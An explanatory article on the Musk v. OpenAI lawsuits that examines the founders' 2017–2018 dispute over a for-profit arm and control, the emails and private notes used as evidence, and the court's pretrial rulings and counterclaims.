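# The 2017–2018 control dispute as evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

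## The two lawsuits and the dispute behind them

In August 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of his co-founders there, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The case is usually called *Musk v. OpenAI*, though its formal caption is *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Musk was its largest donor in the first two years. He accuses Altman and Brockman of taking his money on a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and then building a for-profit business with it. A jury gave its verdict in May 2026.

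Much of the evidence comes from 2017 and early 2018, when the founders argued over whether to add a for-profit company and who would control it. Musk offered this dispute as proof that Altman and Brockman had deceived him, while OpenAI used it to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit under his own control.

### The founders and the money

Musk already ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX when Altman wrote to him in May 2015 about an AI laboratory. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. The two became co-chairs of OpenAI, and Brockman became its chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever left Google to be its chief scientist. Shivon Zilis, who later joined Musk as a plaintiff, carried messages between Musk and the others in 2017.

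OpenAI (2025), in a motion asking the court to decide the case without a trial, says that by 2017 the laboratory needed more capital than donations could supply. The founders discussed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. In September 2017 Musk told the others to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding the laboratory until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman and Sutskever sent similar assurances. A merger with Tesla did not happen either. Musk left the board on 21 February 2018, and OpenAI remained only a nonprofit for the time being.

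*Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened Musk's first lawsuit, lists more than $44 million in gifts: over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, about $3.5 million in each of 2018 and 2019, and smaller sums until September 2020. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presides over the federal case, treated donations of more than $44 million as undisputed in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), but in January 2026 she put the sum at about $38 million. OpenAI's tax filings show roughly $133.2 million in contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020, so on either figure Musk supplied around 30 percent. His lawyers claimed that he provided a majority of the funding for the "first several years", which may be true of the earliest years but is not true of the whole period.

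Much of Musk's money reached OpenAI through intermediaries. Some went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money, and can then only advise the fund on where to send it. Some went through YC, which was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts gifts for a project that doesn't yet have its own tax exemption. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that, because of this route, Musk had made no cash donations to OpenAI at all. Musk also paid the rent on OpenAI's first office.

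On 11 March 2019, about a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that capped its investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the press release, and Musk asked him to say explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July.

### The state suit

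Musk first sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024. His leading claim was breach of contract, and the others were promissory estoppel, breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition and an accounting. Promissory estoppel can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty that can bind people who handle another's money. An accounting here meant an order to show where the donations went.

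The contract was what Musk called the "Founding Agreement". He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 that the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks) for the benefit of humanity, and that it would make its technology open source, subject only to safety considerations. No single document sets out these terms. Musk assembled them from the certificate of incorporation and from emails, chiefly one of June 2015 in which Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and Musk answered "Agree on all." The certificate's open-source term is looser than the one he described. Under it the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which gives its directors considerable discretion.

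Musk dated the breach to 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4 and kept its design secret. He alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology. He also objected to the seat Microsoft obtained on OpenAI's board that autumn. He asked the court to make OpenAI publish its research again, stop it from using its assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman or Microsoft, and declare GPT-4 to be AGI.

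Because Musk placed the breach so late, the control dispute played only a small part in the complaint. He gave it two of 148 paragraphs, under a heading about how Altman and Brockman had repeatedly reaffirmed the Founding Agreement. He alleged that Brockman and others suggested a for-profit, that he refused to fund them without a firm commitment, and that they gave him one. He did not mention wanting a for-profit himself or seeking control of one, and he did not describe the assurances of 2017 as insincere. He alleged that OpenAI had set up OpenAI LP, at least initially, to fund the nonprofit's mission, and he placed the start of the wrongdoing four years after its announcement. The estoppel claim includes the phrase "false promises", and the unfair-competition claim refers to a "false pretense", but Musk brought no claim for fraud.

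OpenAI gave its own account of 2017 within a week. In the *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a 6 March request for a dedicated judge, its lawyers denied any agreement with Musk and wrote that the evidence would show him supporting a for-profit "to be controlled by Musk himself" and dropping the project when the others did not follow his wishes. This prediction proved nothing by itself, but OpenAI published some of Musk's emails that month to support it.

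The defendants then filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint states no valid claim even if every fact alleged in it is true. Musk withdrew the suit "without explanation" (Fortune, 2024) on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing. The state court therefore never decided whether the Founding Agreement was a contract.

### The federal suit

On 5 August 2024 Musk sued again, with new lawyers, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The federal *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) listed fifteen claims, starting with promissory fraud, followed by other fraud and racketeering claims. Breach of contract had dropped to sixth. His lawyers called the nonprofit "the hook for Altman's long con".

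The federal complaint repeats Altman's 2017 assurance but adds that "we now know that was a lie". It alleges that Altman had wanted to convert the nonprofit all along, provided that he ran the resulting company. The state complaint had attributed the for-profit idea to "Mr. Brockman and others", but the federal complaint attributes it to Altman and says Musk "rebuffed" it. It also recasts OpenAI LP as an early step in a plan to do "indirectly what Musk had expressly denied them".

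Musk kept parts of the older theory, still placing the reneging in 2023 and referring to a founding agreement. He also conceded that using a for-profit company to help a nonprofit raise money causes "little concern", and that the issue is "one of degree". This matters for the control dispute because, if a for-profit arm is acceptable in principle, proof that Altman and Brockman discussed one in 2017 does not show that they planned to do anything wrong, and Musk needed evidence of what they meant to do with it.

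OpenAI first replied by pointing back to 2017, with a spokesperson saying in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI* that Musk's earlier emails "continue to speak for themselves". In October its lawyers moved to dismiss and mocked the new order of the claims, writing that the founding agreement was "now lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint". Fortune (2024) also quoted a commentator, Calderón Gómez, who thought Musk would have "a very strong case" if he could produce such an agreement, and would do better as a cofounder with a signed document than as a donor. No signed document has appeared, and Gonzalez Rogers wrote in March 2025 that, apart from emails and social media posts, there was no contract or gift document with terms and conditions.

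Musk amended the complaint on 14 November 2024, expanding it to 26 claims and adding Zilis and xAI, the AI company he had started in March 2023, as plaintiffs. Zilis sued on behalf of OpenAI as a former member of the nonprofit, and Musk also sued on its behalf alongside his personal claims. The new defendants were Microsoft; Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft; Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had observed OpenAI's board meetings; and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whom Musk named only because Bonta had not answered requests to join as a plaintiff. Some of the additions, such as the antitrust claims over investors and shared directors, were unrelated to the events of 2017.

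The November complaint added a claim for breach of charitable trust, which the August complaint had lacked. The US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the amended pleading as alleging that Altman and Brockman solicited millions from Musk while pretending to share his concerns, and knew that he gave on condition that they use the money charitably. This theory requires a gift made for a particular purpose and a recipient who departed from that purpose, but not a bargain between founders. Musk had already cited a California statute on the duty to use donations for the purposes for which a charity sought them in the state suit, where it supported a claim about fiduciary duty. By October 2025 Musk had given up his last contract claim, and the claims ready for trial were charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment.

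### Trust, fraud and unjust enrichment

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property for the specific charitable purpose for which the donor gave it. Much of the disagreement is over the word "specific". Every donor to a charity expects it to pursue its stated mission, and OpenAI argued that a gift for those general purposes creates no trust that a donor can enforce. On that view, Musk had to show a restriction particular to his own gifts. He also needed standing, which is the right to bring the claim. OpenAI's lawyers argued that enforcement is generally the attorney general's responsibility, and that a donor who gave through an intermediary has no remaining interest to protect.

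To prove fraud by false promise, a claimant must show that the speaker did not intend to keep the promise when making it, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it. Someone who promises sincerely and later changes their mind may have breached a contract but has not committed fraud. Altman and Brockman's private intentions in September 2017 hardly mattered under the contract theory of the state suit, but the fraud theory depends almost entirely on them, which is why their private writings from those months became so valuable to Musk. Constructive fraud is a related claim based on a relationship of trust between the parties.

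Unjust enrichment requires a defendant to return a benefit that it would be unfair to keep, even if the parties had no contract. OpenAI answered that Musk had never expected payment for his contributions, and that if the unjust enrichment claim rested on fraud, it would fail along with the fraud claim.

The fraud theory also raised a timing problem that Musk had avoided by dating the breach to 2023. California allows three years to sue for fraud, and the period can start at inquiry notice, when a person knows enough to suspect a wrong and look into it, even without proof. Musk filed the fraud claim in August 2024, so an earlier deceit helps him only if he had no good reason to suspect it before August 2021.

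### What the control dispute could prove

The founders' argument could bear on four matters.

- What Altman and Brockman promised. Musk treats the September 2017 messages as a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. OpenAI calls them "expressions of present feeling", too vague to bind anyone. Proof that Musk had himself been willing to consider a for-profit would also weaken his claim that nonprofit status was a fixed term from 2015 onwards.

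- Whether Musk relied on it. By his own figures roughly $9 million of the $44 million came after 2017, so the assurances of that September cannot have drawn out most of his giving. OpenAI's lawyers add that he had already stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in August 2017, a month before the messages, and that what continued was mainly rent. The earlier gifts have to rest on earlier promises.

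- When Musk knew. Here his best evidence can turn against him. In the message demanding a firm commitment, he wrote that without one he was "just being a fool" who was funding a start-up for free. That helps to show that the nonprofit form mattered to him and that the others knew it. It also suggests that he already suspected them, seven years before he filed the federal suit.

- The motives and credibility of each side. If Altman and Brockman were privately after wealth or control while they reassured Musk, a jury has reason to doubt their account of everything that followed. If Musk wanted the same company for himself, and sued only after founding a competitor, it has reason to doubt his.

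## The emails and private notes of 2017 and 2018

The documents from the control dispute became public in stages. OpenAI published a few emails in March 2024 and a much larger set that December. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's notes through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. More emails and texts came out as trial exhibits in spring 2026. Both sides quoted selectively, so the dates and surrounding messages matter.

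### A for-profit on the table, July and August 2017

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form well before the dispute. In November 2015 he told Altman it was "probably better" to have an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. That same month, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he proposed an independent charity that would put any surplus into its reserves. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". The Neuralink email is probably the better evidence for OpenAI, because Musk was writing to people outside the dispute and had nothing to negotiate. However, he did not propose any change in that email.

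In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's need for money led Musk, Brockman and Sutskever to reconsider its nonprofit structure. On 12 July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should grow from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips it used to train its systems, and that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. The next day Brockman met Musk and texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Brockman sent Musk a written plan for a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project. Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan". On 11 August, after OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

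OpenAI (2024) published these messages in its December post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as proof that Musk had agreed to a for-profit that summer. They show that he was open to one, but not quite that he had agreed, since the clearest statement of his view is Brockman's report of a conversation and Musk did not say in August what the next step was. The July plan is also relevant to the later charge of secrecy. Brockman had told Musk directly that he wanted a for-profit, so the original wish was not hidden from Musk.

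Later in August, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual $5 million quarterly donation, and Musk told him to keep holding it. Zilis wrote to Birchall about filing papers for a for-profit and explained that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely".

On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of a long conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. The two men were asking whether Musk required "absolute control", how many hours he would give the company and how the founders would split the equity. They would accept his having more control only if he gave more time. Their one fixed demand was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI, so power would have to be spread after the first two or three years. Musk replied within minutes that this was "very annoying". He told Zilis to "encourage them to go start a company" and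 said he had had enough.

The exchange supports OpenAI on one point, because it shows that Brockman and Sutskever objected to one-person control weeks before the talks collapsed and did not invent the objection afterwards. Musk can point out that he told them to leave and start their own company, which is different from inviting them to convert the charity. We can't tell from his reply which of their points annoyed him. The reply also wasn't final, because he was negotiating again a week later.

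### The terms Musk sought in September

OpenAI's claim that Musk demanded a majority of the equity rests partly on a text of 4 September. By OpenAI's account, Zilis texted Brockman that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of between 50 and 60 percent. That is second-hand, but it fits a version of the capitalisation table (a list of who owns what share of a company) that Birchall emailed to Musk that month. It gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, with about 16 percent left for employees and others. Birchall described it as the table that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. They had therefore been willing to give Musk his majority, at least as a negotiating position, so the equity alone cannot explain why the talks failed.

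Musk set out his terms for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. He wanted to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company," he wrote, "but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to twelve and perhaps sixteen members. At sixteen, his four seats would give him 25 percent of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

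Musk would start with four votes out of seven, and his control would shrink only as the board grew. But he proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an addition, and Musk would appoint four. He may well have meant what he wrote about losing control quickly, but nothing in the email would have required him to let that happen.

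The evidence that Musk wanted to be chief executive is a letter of 20 September in which Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that he had asked for the post. Altman wanted it too. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the dispute as a power struggle that led to Altman getting the job.

According to OpenAI, Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. at Musk's direction on 15 September 2017. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the founders called a B-corp. The Verge lists a certificate with the same date and legal form among the trial exhibits, though under the name "OpenAI, Inc." In a text that month, Musk told Zilis and others to get going on the B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya". The registration is strong evidence that Musk had gone beyond discussing a for-profit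 company. It does not show that he acted without the others' knowledge, or what would have happened to the nonprofit.

Musk's lawyers quoted his words from notes of a September call to show that OpenAI was to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the longer passage, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a philanthropic venture in the form of "B-corp or C-corp or something". The lawyers' quotation was accurate but misleading without the rest. The longer passage also gives Musk some support, because he said that he "would not shut down the non-profit" and that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up.

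Brockman was weighing the same terms in private. In September he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk relies on this entry to show greed. It shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but also that he had reasons other than money for resisting Musk's control. Brockman wrote it while Musk's terms were still under discussion, before anyone gave Musk the assurances at the centre of the fraud claim, so it cannot by itself show that those assurances were false.

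### The break of 20 September

Sutskever and Brockman sent their letter, titled "Honest Thoughts", at 2:08 p.m. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever he now intended. Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create an AGI dictatorship, and they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same. They told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so much. They also criticised themselves for letting the hope of "financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions, and admitted that they had not spoken their "full truth" in the talks.

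OpenAI cites this letter to show that it "rejected Elon's terms" on principle. The objection does seem principled, given the August email, but "rejected" is too strong. Sutskever and Brockman had been considering their final commitment only the day before. In the letter, they offered to give up equity and personal control to work with Musk, and asked all four founders to meet that same day. The letter also weakens the claim that they concealed their greed, since they told Musk themselves that money had been influencing them.

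Musk ended the talks by email nine minutes later. He began by calling the letter "the final straw" and told them they could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money without "a firm commitment to stay".

This email is poor evidence that Musk had held out for a nonprofit all year. Five days earlier, Birchall had registered the for-profit company on Musk's behalf, and Musk wrote only when Sutskever and Brockman questioned his control of it. He came back to the nonprofit after the for-profit deal had failed. Musk's case depends heavily on reading the email without this context, as the words of a donor who had paid for a charity, suspected that his colleagues wanted a company, and told them to choose.

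Despite this context, Musk did give the others a choice. He wrote again that afternoon that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", and that those terms were no longer on offer. This makes it harder to treat his earlier email as a tactic for winning control. Whatever his motives, the others knew from then on that he would fund a nonprofit but not a start-up of theirs.

It is not entirely clear what Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to. "Stay" could mean that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit or that the two men should not leave. OpenAI favours the second, narrower meaning. It says Zilis explained in October that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to poach staff. It also says Brockman and Sutskever never accepted. A message from Zilis to Musk that September partly fits this account. She wrote that the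 two men would like to continue with the nonprofit but knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't "go off doing something else".

Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's December post gives his reply the same timestamp as Musk's email, but Gonzalez Rogers dated it to the following day in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial. Musk received the other assurances through Zilis, who also reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". None of the three men wrote that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm. Altman had a practical reason to be sincere about keeping the non-profit. He had told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit.

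### What Brockman wrote in November

Brockman's entry for 6 November 2017 is the most important document for Musk's case. It records a conversation with Altman and Sutskever, Brockman's thoughts after a breakfast with Sutskever, and a meeting with Musk. By then Musk was urging them to join Tesla, and they feared he would start a competitor there.

In the conversation, Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could "be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman told the other two that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". After the breakfast, Brockman wrote: "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp." He also worried about what to tell Musk. They could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

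The meaning of that line depends on whether Brockman wrote it before or after the meeting at which Musk received his assurance. Fortune (2026) places it after, which makes it sound like a confession. In the extract that OpenAI published, it comes before Brockman's account of the meeting, and the next lines begin "statement must be" and set out what they could honestly tell Musk, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. The wording favours the reading that Brockman had not yet lied and was trying to avoid doing so.

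But Brockman did not think that he had been candid either. In the same entry he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit without "a very nasty fight". He predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty about "still wanting" a for-profit, "just without him". According to the notes, they told Musk that they wanted more results in the nonprofit and to raise money there. That may have been literally true, but it left out that they would have preferred a company. Other accounts describe a stronger assurance. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at the meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and the judge's order records them as telling him that they remained committed to that structure. If they put it that way, they gave Musk an assurance that Brockman had written they could not give.

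Musk's lawyers ended the quotation before the words "just without him". Those words are a reminder that Musk had also wanted a for-profit, with himself in charge. But they also make the concealment look worse, because Brockman and Sutskever were hiding the plan to exclude him.

After the meeting Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that he was considering whether to remove Musk from the board. Lopatto (2026), reporting on the trial for The Verge, found support for this in other lines that OpenAI's lawyer read from the entry, such as "real decision is fire Elon". Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out", and they did not remove him. The possible removal explains why the subject came up, but Brockman described the theft as a conversion to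 a B-corp. He called such a conversion wrong, which doesn't establish that he planned one.

A few days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". OpenAI left this passage out of its 2026 post, and it is harder to explain as a worry about Musk's control. OpenAI's lawyers, quoted by The Next Web, say the journal quotations as a whole are "staged for maximum misrepresentation", and they point to hundreds of pages of reflective writing around them. That complaint is fair for some of the excerpts, but it does not explain an entry in which Brockman doubted his own honesty.

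The main difficulty for the fraud claim is timing. The entry bears directly on the assurance of 6 November, but by then Musk had stopped his quarterly donations and was mainly paying the rent. It is weaker evidence about the assurances of 21 and 22 September, about six weeks earlier. Musk's best link between the entry and those earlier assurances is the word "still", which suggests that the wish for a for-profit had never gone away. OpenAI says, however, that the entry ends with a list of options in which a well-funded nonprofit came second, after a B-corp with suitable controls and ahead of quitting. The evidence about Altman is even weaker. Brockman recorded in November that Altman was willing to consider a B-corp if the other two were unhappy with the nonprofit. That fits poorly with the assurance Musk received that month, but it does not show that Altman was insincere in September.

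### Tesla and the resignation

On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever wrote to Musk, calling him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world", and Brockman told him it was an honour to work alongside him. Less than two months earlier, Brockman had written that they wanted Musk out. A jury could reasonably hold the flattery against Brockman, though it does not prove fraud.

That month the founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of new digital tokens. OpenAI says Musk at first agreed to it as a way to raise $10 billion, and that it would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support it because OpenAI would lose its credibility. He added that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he saw only two remedies: a major expansion of OpenAI, paid for by much larger donations, or a major expansion of AI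 work at Tesla.

Brockman's answer that evening helps both sides. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that it must "try our best to remain a non-profit", which Musk can treat as another assurance. But Brockman promised only an effort. In the same email he reported a "very large appetite for investments" and said Altman was working on a new fundraising structure, so Musk had good reason to think that outside investors were under discussion.

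Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI in June 2017, proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". He argued that revenue from self-driving cars could pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February 2018, calling Karpathy "exactly right" and Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". The judge's order wrongly attributes the "cash cow" phrase to Musk and dates the proposal to 2017, although Musk did adopt Karpathy's words and had been pressing for a tie to Tesla since at least autumn 2017.

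OpenAI uses the proposal to argue that Musk did not care about nonprofit status, and the argument is strong here. Tesla has shareholders, and Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk in September that its duty to them did not fit OpenAI's mission. But Karpathy did not explain in the email who would own OpenAI's work or whether the charity would survive.

Musk announced his departure on 20 February, though OpenAI's lawyers say his resignation took effect on the 21st. He agreed to keep donating and advising. OpenAI says he told the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, but its post includes no recording or note of this. Around the same time, Zilis asked him whether to stay friendly with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He answered "Close and friendly", and said Tesla would try to recruit three or four of its people. The texts hurt his image as a betrayed benefactor. They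 also suggest that he expected to keep hearing about OpenAI's plans, which is relevant to whether he sued in time.

### OpenAI's defence and Musk's answer

OpenAI set out its defence in a post of 5 March 2024, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues signed. OpenAI (2024) argued that everyone, including Musk, had recognised that the mission needed billions of dollars a year and therefore a for-profit. The post said that Musk wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO", and that he withheld funding during the talks while Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. By its account, the founders refused because they thought it wrong for anyone to have absolute control, and Musk left after proposing the Tesla merger. The post included emails about Tesla and fundraising but none from the September negotiation. OpenAI published those in December,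 on the day it opposed Musk's request for an order stopping its restructuring.

The documents largely support OpenAI's account of what Musk wanted. But OpenAI's wording became stronger between its two posts, from "initial board control" in March to "absolute control" in the December timeline, and Musk's own email fits the earlier version better. The claim that he "walked away" when he didn't get his way is also too simple. He broke off the for-profit talks in September but stayed on the board for another five months, during which he discussed donations, the coin offering and Tesla. His stated reason for losing interest was that OpenAI could not compete with Google. In its posts, OpenAI relies on its own recollection for its further claims that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and spoke of his children controlling AGI.

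Musk responds that discussing a new structure openly differs from promising to keep a nonprofit while planning something else. In the filing that OpenAI reprinted in part, his lawyers acknowledged that the founders had considered a for-profit arm, a partnership and other changes. They argued that Musk had insisted any new entity support the nonprofit's mission, and that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". In November 2025, Musk's lawyers also accused OpenAI of trying to escape liability on technicalities, according to MLex's *Musk argues Microsoft, OpenAI can't avoid US suit over recapitalization* (2025).

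The distinction is sound, but it helps Musk more with the period after September than with his earlier gifts. If he had given $5 million a quarter on the fixed condition that OpenAI remain only a nonprofit, he probably would not have registered a for-profit successor to it. He could reply that a donor may agree to relax a condition without allowing others to drop it, or that his condition was charitable use and not a particular legal form. With the second reply, he would need to show that the later company stopped serving the charity, because OpenAI says that Musk accepted a for-profit alongside a surviving nonprofit in 2017 and that it has the same arrangement now.

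Even if Musk wanted a for-profit until 20 September purely for the sake of control, Altman and Brockman could still have deceived him after the talks collapsed, whether the next day or in November, by promising to keep the nonprofit while intending to replace it. His earlier wishes don't show what they intended. OpenAI's lawyers overstated their case when they wrote in October 2025 that there was "no evidence" that the co-founders had misled him in 2017. Brockman's doubts about his own honesty are evidence of it, even if a jury might find them insufficient. But Musk's part in the negotiation makes it harder for him to prove that he was deceived. He had read Brockman's plan for a for-profit in July and the admission about financial return in September, and he knew that the men now reassuring him had wanted a for-profit company only days before.

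## The pretrial rulings and OpenAI's counterclaims

Gonzalez Rogers first had to weigh the 2017 emails when Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting before trial. He filed the motion in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 29 November 2024, while OpenAI was considering a new corporate structure. She heard argument on 4 February 2025 and denied the motion on 4 March.

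To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that he is likely to win the case, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm (which money cannot later put right) without the order, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California also allow a sliding scale. A plaintiff who raises "serious questions" but cannot show likely success may still get an order if the balance of hardship tips sharply in his favour and he meets the other two requirements.

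### The antitrust, board and self-dealing requests

Musk, Zilis and xAI asked for four orders, three of which had little to do with the control dispute. They wanted to stop OpenAI from making investors promise not to fund its rivals, but their main evidence was three news articles. xAI could not produce a declaration from any investor, and it had raised more than $11 billion in the meantime. The plaintiffs also wanted to bar OpenAI and Microsoft from sharing directors, but Hoffman and Templeton had both left OpenAI's board before Musk made that claim.

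They also wanted to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest. The California statute on self-dealing lets only certain people sue, such as a charity's current members and directors, or someone with the attorney general's permission. Musk and Zilis were no longer members and had no such permission. The attorney general refused Musk's application that spring, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

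### The "toss-up" over a charitable trust

Musk's remaining request was for an order barring OpenAI from converting to a for-profit or transferring its important assets. It depended on whether his gifts had created a contract or a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers reviewed seven email exchanges that Musk offered as proof, dated between June 2015 and September 2017, along with his much later posts on X. Most of the early emails express shared hopes and mention no condition on a gift. In one from April 2016, Musk wrote that AI should not be "controlled by any one company or person", which fits poorly with the terms he sought the following year.

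Two of the exchanges came from the control dispute. The judge described Musk's email of 20 September 2017 as expressing annoyance at "ostensible moves towards a profit motive". That is Musk's reading, and she did not mention that he was replying to a letter about his own control. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence the donations came with any commitment, and called the emails "highly suggestive".

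She set them against evidence that Musk had considered "the possibility of being the one to turn OpenAI into a for-profit". For this she cited docket entry 32-17, which Musk's own lawyers had filed as Exhibit 16 to his amended complaint, but she neither quoted nor described it. The emails she cites from that complaint are in date order, and this exhibit comes three places after the September 2017 exchange, so it probably dates from the following months, when Musk was pressing for a tie to Tesla.

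She called the likelihood of success a "toss-up" and denied the order. On the sliding scale, a toss-up might have been enough if the other factors had been strong. But she treated those factors as dependent on whether a trust existed, so they could not make up for doubt about that.

The judge thought that if there was a trust, Musk was right about nearly everything else. OpenAI's founding documents stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intent to enrich themselves, so she saw no unfairness in preserving the existing structure for a short time. She also accepted that harm is "significant and irreparable" when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. That harm fell more on taxpayers, who had subsidised the donations through tax deductions, than on Musk. She found that Musk had standing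 as a donor, at least for the purposes of the motion, and offered a trial on the trust claim in autumn 2025. She expected that the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

Accounts of the result differed. OpenAI's lawyers correctly wrote that the judge had denied the motion "in its entirety". Fortune (2025) put more weight on the fact that she had strongly indicated she would be inclined to block OpenAI's plan if Musk proved a trust, though legal experts told the magazine that the existence of one was debatable. The headline on O'Brien and Ortutay's (2025) report, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*, also included the words "she'd be happy to hold a trial". OpenAI won the ruling and could keep working on its restructuring. Musk's gains, an early trial and a favourable view of the harm, would help him only if he could prove the trust.

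### The offer of $97.375 billion

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent on behalf of a group of investors that included xAI. They offered $97.375 billion for all of the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

OpenAI had already asked to put the letter before the judge. Its lawyers argued that Musk could not consistently try to block any transfer of the assets while trying to buy them himself. Musk's lawyers answered that the letter was "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction. Gonzalez Rogers admitted the letter but wrote in a footnote that she did not need to consider it, because Musk had failed to meet his burden anyway. She added that the letter "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

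The footnote makes sense as a comment on Musk's own position, because by offering to buy the assets he seems to accept that money could compensate the charity for losing them. It is less convincing against the harm she described in the body of the order. If that harm is the use of tax-subsidised gifts to build a private business, Musk's willingness to buy the result does not reduce it.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

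The counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed on 9 April centred on the offer. The nonprofit and two of its subsidiaries brought them against Musk and xAI, without Altman or Brockman as claimants. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for tortious interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongfully disrupting a relationship from which someone else expects to benefit, in this case relationships with investors, employees and customers.

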